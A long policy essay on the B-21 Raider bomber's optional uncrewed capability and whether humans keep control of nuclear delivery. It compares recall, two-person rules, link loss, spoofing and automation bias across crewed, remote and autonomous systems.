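# The Optionally Crewed B-21 Bomber and Human Control of Nuclear Delivery

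## How a nuclear weapon is delivered and where people can stop it

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the US Air Force. It will carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and it is designed so that it could one day fly without a crew. This raises the question of what a person aboard the bomber adds once a president has ordered a nuclear strike. Answers often fail to distinguish between a human decision to use nuclear weapons, a human controlling the aircraft and a human sitting in it. If pilots flew the bomber from the ground over a radio link, humans would still make the decision and control the aircraft, but nobody would be aboard. A ballistic missile is launched by human decision, but once it is in flight nobody controls it or rides in it.

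The aircraft is close to entering service. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet lists it as dual-capable, meaning it can carry nuclear and conventional weapons, and gives a planned fleet of at least 100. It first flew in 2023. On 13 November 2026 the Air Force announced that a B-21 had released a weapon for the first time, a conventional one, on a test flight the week before. Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, counts two flying test aircraft out of a planned six and considers the goal of operational service in 2027 aggressive. Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota is due to receive the first operational aircraft that year, and the Air Force plans to fly them with two pilots. According to Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*, the bomber's expected nuclear weapons are the B61-12 gravity bomb and the AGM-181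 cruise missile.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) cover only the older B-2 and B-52H, but they are still the best public guide to how a nuclear-armed B-21 would operate.

### The order

Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the decision.

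*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs how a president orders a nuclear strike, partly from interviews with former officials. The president first confers with commanders and advisers. He picks from a book of prepared strike options, or asks US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up a new one, and then proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into an emergency action message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre could send it within a minute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the network that warns of attack and carries such orders has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

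The people who can object to an order are mainly near the top of the chain of command. Robert Kehler, a general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should first ask the president for more information. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Knight-Boyle argues that people further down the chain have almost no way of knowing why the order was given, so they cannot judge whether it is lawful. Her main example is the missile officer in an underground bunker. A bomber crew that has spent hours in the air during a crisis may know a little more, but no published procedure calls for consulting the crew.

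The U.S. Air Force's doctrine publication *Nuclear Operations* (2020) also leaves subordinate commanders "very little flexibility" in carrying out a nuclear plan. Once a valid order arrives, crews must respond promptly by a standard procedure. They check that the order is authentic, but others are responsible for judging whether it is wise.

### Take-off and the order to proceed

A bomber can take off before the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. U.S. Air Force safety rules permit flights with weapons in a strike configuration on direct orders, as part of a deployment or dispersal, or when an attack is imminent and the aircraft must leave to survive. Commanders decide whether to launch the bomber, though that decision can be about saving the aircraft. The crew follows their order and keeps its nuclear switches off, under sealed covers, until it has authority to prepare the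 weapons.

Sending armed bombers towards an enemy on a mere warning would be reckless without a rule for what they do next, and the U.S. Air Force worked one out in the 1950s. Its 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (the Joint Chiefs of Staff) describes a scheme named "Fail Safe", in which crews would fly towards their targets and turn for home at a set point unless they received a "go" word. In tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft. The Chief of Staff wrote that bombers could therefore take off "without the slightest risk" on an uncertain warning.

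The evidence was weaker than that because the tests measured how often crews received the order to attack. The memorandum includes no figure for how often crews who heard nothing turned back. The scheme also had a drawback, since in a real war the 5% of crews who did not receive the order would have gone home.

Burr (2001) writes in *Launch on Warning* that President Eisenhower approved a system of this kind, called "Positive Control", in 1958. In Burr's account, the bombers would orbit near Soviet territory until they received an order to continue or turn back. The National Security Archive describes how this worked during "Head Start", an exercise that autumn in which B-52s flew from Maine around the clock. Crews heard frequent routine messages that needed no reply, and only a different, specific message would commit them to combat.

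Commanders can stop a strike by withholding the order to proceed or by recalling the bomber after giving that order. A bomber waiting for the order turns back if it receives nothing, so a radio failure would also stop the strike. A recall, which orders the bomber home before it releases its weapons, works only if the message arrives. If it doesn't, the crew presumably carries on, though the published rules do not cover this case.

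Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 1958 procedure survives. U.S. Air Force doctrine states that most details of nuclear planning are classified, and the public documents give no turn-back points or message formats. But the 2024 safety rules mention a "failed-safe point". On aircraft with cockpit controls for the permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent arming, crews must relock their weapons after that point or when they receive a recall message. The rules don't define the term, but it seems to come from the 1958 procedure.

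False alarms show why the ability to stop a strike matters. Burr recounts that in 1980 President Carter's national security adviser took a call in the middle of the night reporting an attack by 2,200 Soviet missiles. Someone had put an exercise tape into a warning computer. The United States could have recalled any bombers it sent in response, but not missiles. As early as 1960, National Security Council planners had doubted the wisdom of firing "irrecallable" weapons on the basis of warning-system data alone.

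### Release, and why it takes two people

In an emergency, commanders may depart from most of the safety rules, but not from the rule that no one expends a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

On the B-2, the pilot and the mission commander each have a consent panel, with separate switches for unlocking the weapons and for enabling prearming, a step that readies them for use. The B-52H has a consent panel for the pilot and another panel for controlling the weapons. The layout reflects the two-person rule, which, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), is meant to stop a lone individual from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice when the other is doing it wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the nuclear doctrine that binds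 all the services, ranks the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security.

The rule covers moving the bomber on the ground as well as releasing the weapon. Two qualified aircrew must be in a nuclear-armed bomber while it taxis, and two authorised people must be in the cockpit while a vehicle tows it. An uncrewed bomber could not meet these requirements as written. The Air Force could put two operators in a ground station and have each check the other, but it would need to rewrite the rules first.

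These procedures form part of nuclear surety, the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Defense Department sets four standards:

- A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release one without proper orders.
- Nobody may do so inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
- The weapons must have adequate security.

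None of the four mentions a person aboard the aircraft. They describe results, and a crew is one way to achieve them, along with locks, codes and warhead design.

Surety is mostly about prevention, but commanders also want the weapon to arrive when the president orders it. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a Strategic Command requirement for tests that run from message transmission to weapon release. The results are secret. A crew that hesitated after receiving a valid order would presumably count as a failure in these tests, which is a reason for caution about describing the crew as a last check on the president.

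### Five systems compared

A human is in the loop for a step if a person must act before the system can take it. A human is on the loop if the system can proceed without a person, but someone supervises and can intervene. These terms help in comparing bombers with other weapons as long as we name the step, because the same weapon may have a human in the loop for launch but nobody on the loop afterwards.

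Knight-Boyle explains that five crews of two officers look after each squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, the US land-based ballistic missile, and that the crews turn keys to "vote" for a launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews, six officers in all, refused. A bomber crew has more control over its own weapons because nothing in the public rules lets another crew release them from elsewhere, although commanders could send a different weapon to the same target.

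The table compares the Minuteman with two kinds of crewed bomber mission and two hypothetical bombers. The entries for the hypothetical bombers are inferences about how they might work, because no official procedure for them is public.

| System | Last human act | Last moment to stop the strike | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missile | At least two launch crews turn their keys | Just before launch | Crews without a valid order do not fire. A missile already in flight continues |
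| Crewed bomber with gravity bombs | The crew releases the bomb near the target | Just before release | Without an order to proceed, the crew turns back under the 1958 procedure (current details are classified). With one, it presumably continues |
| Crewed bomber with nuclear cruise missiles | The crew launches the missile at a distance from the target | Just before the missile's launch | As above for the bomber. A missile already in flight continues |
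| Remotely piloted bomber (hypothetical) | Operators on the ground command the release | Just before release, if the link still works | Onboard software turns back, circles or continues, depending on what its designers chose |
| Autonomous bomber (hypothetical) | Depends on the design: an order to take off, an order to proceed, or consent to release sent by radio | Just before release if the aircraft accepts a recall. Otherwise, the last human act | Software follows a preset rule, which could be to turn back |

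The remotely piloted bomber depends on communications more than any other system here does. A crew in the air needs to receive one short message, and in 1958 it did not have to answer routine ones. Operators on the ground would need a two-way link for as long as they meant to fly the aircraft and see what it was doing. If that link broke, they could no longer take part in releasing a weapon, and the aircraft would have to act without them.

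Human control of an autonomous bomber depends almost entirely on which steps its designers reserve for people. Software could follow the rule that the bomber turns for home when no code arrives, so an uncrewed aircraft might still wait for a human order to proceed and might still accept a recall. It could also be designed to take off with its final instructions and accept no further orders, which would leave people no chance to stop the strike after take-off.

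A cruise missile flies the last leg of the mission with no one aboard, even when the bomber has a full crew. This is already normal practice for the B-52H, because the only nuclear weapon that the 2024 safety rules authorise for it is a cruise missile, the AGM-86B. The Air Force expects the replacement missile, the AGM-181, to be ready for service in 2030. Davis (2026), the general who commands the bomber force, told the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that bombers with the new missile would provide a "recallable/re-targetable" capability. That description referred to the bombers, and the safety rules contain no procedure for calling back an AGM-86B after launch. A B-21 crew carrying gravity bombs could therefore turn back until it was close to the target, whereas a crew carrying cruise missiles would make its last decision much earlier, when it launched them.

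## The B-21: an uncrewed option and a crewed nuclear mission

The B-21 replaced the Next-Generation Bomber, which the Pentagon had wanted in service by 2018. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, stopped that project in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force B-21 Raider Long-Range Strike Bomber* (2019), officials had not yet settled whether the earlier bomber should be able to fly uncrewed or carry nuclear weapons. Either ability would have made it costlier and more complex. The Pentagon chose both for the B-21, which left open whether it could ever fly uncrewed while carrying nuclear weapons.

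### The requirement

Gates was more interested in an uncrewed bomber than the Air Force was. In May 2009 he told lawmakers that the next bomber might have no pilot, and that progress in uncrewed technology was one of his reasons for stopping the old project. A week later General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said he wanted the new bomber to be nuclear capable, "and that means it probably should be manned", Government Executive's *Air Force chief is wary of pilotless bomber* (2009) reported. He added that the Pentagon "would have to think seriously" before it put nuclear weapons on an aircraft without a pilot.

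Schwartz had reason to be careful. Gates had fired the previous chief of staff and the Air Force secretary after the service mishandled nuclear weapons and components, and Schwartz's first priority was to put the nuclear force in order. Even so, he said "probably" and gave his own view of what was sensible, without citing any rule.

Lieutenant General David Deptula, who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance, was blunter when asked about an uncrewed nuclear bomber around the same time. "We could do it, [but] why would you?" he replied, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the notable exception among senior officers. He doubted that the bomber needed a crew.

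*The Obama Bomber*, a January 2010 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, went further than Schwartz had. It argued that the Pentagon would find it "virtually impossible" to put nuclear weapons on the bomber without someone in the cockpit, because the danger of a mishap would be too great. The editorial cited no regulation for this, and the magazine belongs to the Air Force Association, which lobbies for the service. But it did identify a real conflict between long flights and the nuclear mission. An uncrewed bomber could circle for days waiting for a target to appear, and the Air Force would lose that advantage if it had to put people aboard for the nuclear mission.

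An optionally crewed aircraft offered a way around the problem because it could carry a crew on nuclear missions and fly without one on some conventional missions. In January 2011, Gates announced a nuclear-capable bomber that would have "the option of being remotely piloted", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. His wording implied a pilot on the ground, but later documents use the vaguer word "unmanned", which also covers an aircraft that flies itself.

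The best documentary evidence is an audit that the Pentagon's Inspector General completed on 8 September 2015, seven weeks before Northrop Grumman won the contract. The aircraft was then called the Long Range Strike Bomber. The War Zone, a defence news site, obtained the audit two years later under the Freedom of Information Act and described it in *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable*. One of the few legible requirements is that the bomber be "capable of manned and unmanned operations". The same phrase appears in an attached directive from the defence secretary, which told the Air Force to balance range, payload and survivability against production cost.

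According to the audit, the basic aircraft was to have all the hardware and software needed to carry, pre-arm and release the B61-12 nuclear bomb. It was to be certified to do so within two years of entering service, a deadline Congress had set. The passages that The War Zone published neither restrict nuclear missions to crewed flights nor allow uncrewed ones. This is weak evidence either way, because the Air Force blacked out most of the text before release.

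The War Zone took the audit to mean that the bomber would fly uncrewed much earlier in its life than people had assumed. But later, in 2019, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the first aircraft would have crews and that uncrewed flight might be possible several years after the bomber entered service. It expected nuclear certification sooner, after about two years. If that order holds, the first B-21s to carry nuclear weapons will have crews whatever the policy is, because they won't yet be able to fly without one.

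### Doubts about reliability and cost

Lieutenant General James Kowalski headed Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs bombers and land-based missiles and would operate the new bomber. At the Air Force Association's conference, probably in September 2011, he told reporters that he had "not seen a good argument" that flying uncrewed would give a global strike aircraft any significant advantage. He described himself as "not particularly vested either way".

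Kowalski also doubted that the technology was reliable enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue* reports that he asked whether simulation and artificial intelligence were good enough to produce an expensive aircraft "that consistently comes back to a US base" and provides "surety" in a chaotic environment. This doubt is dated, since he was judging the software of 2011. His question about what the Air Force would gain from an empty cockpit still applies, because the answer depends more on the mission than on the software.

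In May 2012 Kowalski raised a more practical obstacle, telling an audience on Capitol Hill that cost was "probably going to make it difficult to afford an unmanned solution up front", according to Nextgov's *General*. He thought industry would find it a real challenge and that cost might decide the matter. The Pentagon had capped the price at $550 million per aircraft, and Schwartz had acknowledged that the programme risked cancellation if it exceeded that.

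Two outside analysts disagreed about the cost of building the bomber to fly both with and without a crew. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, had "no doubt" that doing so would cost more. He expected the Air Force to keep the pilots if it had to choose, because removing them would be "inconceivable" for too many missions, including nuclear delivery. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called a crewed-only bomber a "bad idea". He speculated that the uncrewed version might, under certain circumstances, add less than 2% to the programme's cost. He put the price of 100 bombers at roughly $50 billion, so the addition would be less than $1 billion in total, or less than $10 million per aircraft.

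Neither man offered a detailed estimate, and later figures only partly settle the dispute. When the Pentagon chose Northrop Grumman in 2015, its independent estimate for the winning design was $511 million per aircraft, $39 million under the cap. Spring's $10 million would have fitted into that gap. But no public breakdown shows how much of the $511 million covered features that would allow uncrewed flight later, or what the remaining work would cost. Kowalski was right that the option would not come "up front", but it is unclear whether money was the reason.

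In *The US Long Range Strike Bomber*, written shortly after the contract award, Justin Bronk and Timothy Stafford of the British defence think tank RUSI argued that optional crewing had a deeper problem than cost. An aircraft designed to fly only without a crew can omit the cockpit and life-support equipment, which saves weight and space. Bronk and Stafford pointed out that the new bomber would have to keep all of this for its nuclear missions. It would also need either data links that an enemy might detect or interrupt, or more complicated software. They concluded that the design would combine the costs and weaknesses of both kinds of aircraft without the benefits of either. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they also granted that an uncrewed bomber could stay up longer than a crew could stay awake, and a B-21 flying without a crew would keep that benefit.

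### Officials on nuclear missions

In December 2014, a senior defence official spoke anonymously to a reporter for Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*. When the reporter asked whether the bomber could ever be fully uncrewed, the official said he did not expect to see drones in the "dynamic, contested" airspace where a nuclear-armed bomber might fly. When asked what advantages a drone might have, he instead listed the advantages of having pilots in the cockpit, noting that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to.

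That last remark was probably an allusion to Iran, which had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011. According to Popular Science, the Iranians had probably jammed the drone's communications and fed it false coordinates. The official also discussed what would happen if an uncrewed aircraft received wrong or false instructions. The article ends by calling it "safe to assume" that pilots will always be aboard for nuclear missions, but this was the journalist's conclusion. The official said what he expected and gave some reasons, but he did not describe a rule.

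By 2016 some analysts were treating the rule as settled. In May of that year, Kelley Sayler and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Defense One for an uncrewed option from the bomber's first day in service. Their article, *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1*, mentions in brackets that the Air Force "has also said no nuclear missions will take place without crew aboard". They did not contest this, and their argument was about conventional war.

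The case for an uncrewed B-21 rested mainly on endurance. With refuelling in the air, the bomber could stay up for days and wait in or near enemy territory for a target such as a mobile missile launcher to appear. It could also fly more sorties in a long campaign. Supporters thought the extra cost would be marginal because aircraft already had much of the automation. Software on the Navy's F-35C, for instance, helped pilots take off from and land on carriers, and similar features on the B-21 could reduce pilots' training hours and wear on the airframes.

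This argument seems to pass a test set earlier by Christopher Miller, a retired lieutenant general who had been in charge of the Air Force's strategic plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits* reports that he told a conference that sparing crews from danger was not enough to justify removing them. The bomber would have to do something it could not do with people aboard, such as supporting ground troops for longer than a crew could last. Sayler and Scharre's answer also meets part of Kowalski's objection, though they gave no figures for how often commanders would need a bomber to loiter for days.

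They proposed that uncrewed B-21s fly in teams with crewed aircraft, whose pilots would keep command of the mission. They saw the Air Force's culture as the main obstacle, noting that the service had only recently approved automatic take-off and landing for its Reaper drones, years after other services had adopted such technology. Culture may explain some of the delay, but it is a less convincing explanation for the nuclear missions, where officials worried specifically about lost links and false commands.

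The clearest statement on nuclear missions by a named official came in September 2016, at the conference where the Air Force announced the name Raider. "We're planning on being manned," said General Robin Rand, who by then led Global Strike Command, though he said other systems supporting the bomber would be uncrewed. He added that, if pressed, he liked having a man or woman in the loop, "particularly as we do the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons".

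Randall Walden, whose Rapid Capabilities Office was managing the bomber's development, replied that uncrewed flight was still a stated requirement and that the question was "the right timing" for adding it. This did not really contradict Rand, because Walden was responsible for what the aircraft would be able to do and Rand for how the Air Force would use it.

Rand evidently used "in the loop" to mean "in the cockpit", although operators on the ground can be in the loop too. He did not say what a person aboard would do that an operator with a radio link could not.

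No Air Force directive that bans uncrewed nuclear missions appears to be public. The public record contains remarks instead: Schwartz's "probably", the unnamed official's expectation and Rand's "I like". Rand's wording is the most telling because, as the general in charge of the bombers, he could have cited a binding rule if one had existed in September 2016, but he spoke of his own preference. Bronk and Stafford wrote of a "requirement" for crews on nuclear missions, as if it were formal, and a classified document may contain one. On the public evidence, however, Sayler and Scharre's sentence describes a preference that senior officers held consistently for years and that a later commander could change.

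### The companion drone

The Air Force also considered building a separate uncrewed aircraft to work with the B-21 but cancelled it, which did not necessarily end the idea of an uncrewed bomber. In December 2021, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described a plan for the B-21 to work with up to five drones under a pilot's control, though the drones would not necessarily have flown beside it, Janes reported.

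Kendall dropped the idea in 2022, saying that a drone with a range similar to the bomber's was "not turning out to be cost effective" (Flying, *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone*). Leaving out the crew can make a small aircraft much cheaper, but the crew accounts for only a small part of a large aircraft's weight and cost.

Kendall's decision did not affect the B-21's ability to fly uncrewed. Just before the bomber's public unveiling that December, a source who knew the programme told The War Zone and other reporters that the option was still part of its development. But his reasoning weakens the argument that using this option would save on the purchase price. If designing a large aircraft without a crew saves little, then flying one without a crew when it already has seats and life support must save even less. The main remaining reasons to fly it uncrewed are endurance,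 crew safety and the cost of training.

### One pilot, two pilots or none

The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet describes the B-21 as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". This describes the design and doesn't mean the bomber can fly uncrewed today. In January 2026, General Stephen Davis, who now leads Global Strike Command, was asked whether the B-21 would still be optionally crewed. He called that "a future capability for the aircraft" in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*. For now, he was preparing crews to be at Ellsworth when the first bomber arrived. He gave no date for uncrewed flight and did not discuss whether it would extend to nuclear missions.

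At the time, the Air Force was deciding a smaller question, whether both seats in the cockpit should go to pilots. Davis's predecessor, General Thomas Bussiere, had proposed pairing one pilot with a weapon systems officer, who manages sensors and weapons. In a memo to Air Force leaders and the head of Strategic Command on 15 August 2025, he wrote that flying the Raider would take a blend of skills, including electronic warfare, sensor management and replanning in combat. The trade magazine Aviation Week revealed the memo that November. The Air Force confirmed the recommendation but called it "pre-decisional".

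The proposal looked to some observers like a step towards uncrewed flight. The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* reasoned that the Air Force would consider a single pilot on very long flights only if the aircraft could do much of the flying itself. This inference is plausible but indirect. Aviation Week offered a simpler explanation, that the second officer would learn how to fly the bomber in an emergency, as weapon systems officers on the F-15E fighter already do. The War Zone described fully uncrewed B-21 flights as "very aspirational". Such flights would remove the need to rescue a downed crew, but would also risk an aircraft full of secret technology with nobody aboard.

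On 9 July 2026 the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21. Its announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, explains in general terms that leaders decided, after an analysis of the bomber's capabilities, that two pilots "optimally" supported its missions. The service did not want to lose the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, so it will train some of them as B-21 pilots. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that a second pilot lets one sleep while the other flies. Davis had recalled in January that the Air Force held the same debate over the B-2 and settled on two pilots partly because the aircraft were so expensive and so few.

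None of these reasons concerns control of nuclear weapons, and the announcement does not mention uncrewed flight. Bussiere's plan would also have put two people in the cockpit, so the Air Force could have kept two-person control of the weapons under either arrangement.

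## Arguments over uncrewed nuclear bombers and their use in the AI debate

General James Cartwright made the simplest case against requiring a crew in 2011, when he pointed out that nobody rides in a ballistic or cruise missile. The United States has armed both with nuclear weapons for decades. Anyone who accepts these missiles but objects to an uncrewed bomber has to explain what makes the bomber different.

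### Lowther's nuclear drone

Two years earlier, Adam Lowther, a researcher at the Air Force Research Institute, had proposed an aircraft that would have put Cartwright's point into practice. He argued in *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) that the Air Force should replace its nuclear bombers with a stealthy drone dedicated to nuclear strike. He wanted to base it on the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet the Navy was funding, and arm it with two B61 bombs. It would cost $150 million, compared with about $1 billion for the crewed bomber the Air Force was then planning.

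The drone would keep the features that people value in a bomber. It could circle if it lost track of a mobile target, and commanders could recall it any time before it released its weapons. It would be less than half the size of a B-52H and need a much shorter runway, so the Air Force could spread the drones across more bases in a crisis. The drones could also fly through radiation that might kill a pilot.

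Lowther's $150 million drone looks less economical per bomb. It would cost $75 million for each bomb it carried, about the same as a $1 billion bomber carrying 14, and the B-2 can carry 16. Lowther reached the $1 billion figure by assuming that the new bomber would cost half as much as a B-2, and he gave neither a breakdown of the drone's price nor its range. Range matters because Kendall later dropped the B-21's companion drone over the cost of matching the bomber's range.

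Lowther described his critics' objections fairly but mostly did not rebut them. They said that a drone could not adapt to surprises as a pilot could, and many aviators felt that a crew brought more accountability and "moral certainty" to a nuclear mission. He granted that these concerns had some merit but replied that the benefits were greater. He responded more specifically to the fear that a group such as al-Qaeda might obtain a weapon from a crashed drone. He suggested a safer warhead, which might help but would not make a crash less likely.

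### Taking off before the decision

The best reply to Cartwright is that a crew launches a missile after the president decides to use nuclear weapons, but a bomber may already be in the air when the president decides. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this a fundamental difference, because leaders can send an aircraft on patrol and bring it back. In their view, leaders who sent an uncrewed nuclear bomber on patrol would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to a radio link and onboard software.

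That claim is too strong for an aircraft whose bombs stay locked until a code arrives with the president's order. If its software failed on patrol, it might crash or land in the wrong country, but the locks should still prevent a nuclear explosion. The claim is more accurate once the order has gone out and the weapons are unlocked. Still, a patrol leaves much more time for something to go wrong with the weapon. A drone might circle for days before any decision to strike, whereas a ballistic missile flies by itself for about half an hour after the president has decided.

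Patrols with crews were dangerous too. From July 1961 the Air Force kept a dozen nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying nuclear bombs*. It ended these patrols in January 1968, when a B-52 carrying four thermonuclear bombs crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, two years after another crash in Spain. Their crews did not prevent either accident. The timing argument is therefore an objection to sending any armed bomber on patrol, and it is a stronger objection to an uncrewed one only if a crew would handle the trouble better.

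### When the link fails

People who want crews aboard nuclear bombers often mention that commanders can recall the aircraft. Nextgov gave this as background to Hans Kristensen's objection to removing the pilot from nuclear missions. It added that a preprogrammed drone might reduce the role of human judgement.

The word "preprogrammed" matters because people lose the chance to change their minds if nobody can reach a drone after take-off. But Lowther's drone would accept a recall order, so as long as its radio works, the need for recall is not a reason to put anyone aboard.

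If an enemy jammed the radio, a crewed bomber would miss a recall order just as a drone would, and the drone's software could follow the same rule as a crew about when to turn back. But the crew could still judge everything else, such as whether the aircraft was damaged or off course, and act on it, while a drone's operator on the ground would have lost contact.

An enemy might also "spoof" the aircraft by sending it false signals that it accepts as real. Codes protect the order to attack whether or not there is a crew. Navigation is a bigger worry, because a bomber that mistakes its position could land in or bomb the wrong place. Pilots rely on satellite navigation too, but they might notice that something is wrong.

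Iran's capture of an RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone in December 2011 is the usual example, although the cause is still disputed. Silicon UK reported that Iranian officials first claimed that air defences had shot the drone down, while the US military admitted that its operators had "lost control". An unnamed Iranian engineer said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan.

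American officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. One of them called the engineer's story "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack?*, and the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted it too. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, thought the photographs ruled out a crash or a shootdown, and that the drone's fail-safes must have failed because otherwise it would have flown home. According to an extract in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), WIRED magazine interviewed the GPS researcher Todd Humphreys and judged spoofing plausible but much harder than Iran made it sound.

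Both governments' later accounts agree that the operators lost control and the drone didn't return. If a nuclear bomber were lost this way, an enemy could end up with its bombs, whether the cause was a hacker or a faulty part. The case is much weaker evidence that an enemy could order a captured bomber to attack. Even the Iranian engineer said that his side had misled the drone's navigation without cracking its control signals. One lost surveillance drone is also too little evidence to estimate how often a better-protected aircraft would fail.

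### What crews can do and what they get wrong

A crew's clearest advantage over a remote operator is physical access to the aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues argue that someone aboard a hacked aircraft could disable the affected system or cut it off with a physical switch. This is a better reason for a crew than General Robin Rand's statement that he liked having a person in the loop. But a B-21 crew couldn't switch off every system, because the aircraft is a flying wing, a shape that pilots can control only with a computer's help.

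In its 2010 editorial, Air & Space Forces Magazine added that remote pilots know less about what is happening around them because they depend on the aircraft's sensors. That is true, but the crew of a stealth bomber flying at night would depend on many of the same sensors.

Some people also trust a pilot more because the pilot's life is at stake. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald surveyed soldiers who call in air strikes and found that they tended to prefer aircraft with pilots aboard. The soldiers believed pilots with "skin in the game" would perform better, but Horowitz and colleagues, who describe the survey, note there was no evidence for this. Other military personnel dispute the survey's finding and say troops are learning to trust drones.

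Crews also make mistakes without enemy interference. In August 2007 a crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real. Ground staff had loaded the wrong missiles, and the crew didn't catch the error. Lowther opened his article with this incident because it had made the Pentagon re-examine its whole nuclear force. The incident suggests that a crew can have full control of an aircraft without having control of its weapons.

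More automation can make people worse at catching errors. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it failed to flag. They also trusted the aid over their own judgement, even when their training suggested the plane was in danger. In 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. A human made the final decision to fire each time, but the operators believed a radar system that was wrong. Army researchers later concluded that the crews had in effect handed control to the machine.

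The Patriot operators were on the ground, so their case shows only that the authority to say no isn't enough. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer comparison for a bomber. Its pilots were aboard and could fly the plane by hand, but they misunderstood how its automation would respond, and everyone on the flight died. A B-21 crew will also depend on software. They could stop some failures that a remote operator couldn't, but only if they noticed and understood them.

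### Why an insecure state might want one

Scharre wrote the 2019 paper with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Alexander Velez-Green, a defence analyst. They start from a familiar problem in nuclear planning, that weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never work otherwise. Their main prediction is that a state might risk an accident by adding automation if it fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, but has little reason to do so if it is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

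Uncrewed bombers could appeal to such a state because they can stay in the air, where a strike on their bases can't destroy them. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours. The paper also mentions a 64-day record for an aircraft that could refuel, but a crewed Cessna set that record in 1958. Some weaker states might also see drones as a cheaper way to reach distant targets, although cheap drones would be easier to shoot down. A ruler who feared a coup might like automated nuclear forces because they would need only a few trusted people to run them.

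Scharre had made a similar point two years earlier, when Jeremy Hsu interviewed him for Discover Magazine's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*. He named North Korea, Pakistan and India as states whose forces are vulnerable in ways that US forces are not. He said nobody in the US defence community seemed to be promoting the idea, but he wanted the Pentagon to study what it would do if another country tried it.

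The prediction is plausible, but fear could also have the opposite effect. A country with a few dozen warheads would lose a noticeable share of them if one drone disappeared, so it might prefer to hide missiles in tunnels or on trucks.

Horowitz and colleagues describe several ways in which such a drone could start or widen a war:

- **Loss of control.** A fault, or a situation that the designers hadn't foreseen, could send the aircraft somewhere its owner didn't intend. The other side might take this for an attack.
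- **Hacking by a third party.** Someone could seize one country's drone and attack another with it, so that the victim strikes back at the drone's owner. The authors call this "catalytic escalation" and consider it less likely.
- **Choosing the wrong target.** If the weapon selected its own target, it could hit something that its owner meant to spare, or even a country outside the war.

Removing the radio link would close one route for hackers, though an enemy could still plant malicious software through the equipment that ground crews use for maintenance. It would also leave commanders unable to recall the aircraft. This trade-off between security and recall is the paper's most useful point about bombers. A crew on board eases the problem because they only need to receive short coded messages, and nobody has to fly the aircraft remotely.

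The authors also judged in 2019 that machine-learning systems were too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, but better software won't stop an enemy from jamming a radio or tampering with maintenance equipment.

### Russia's bomber and torpedo

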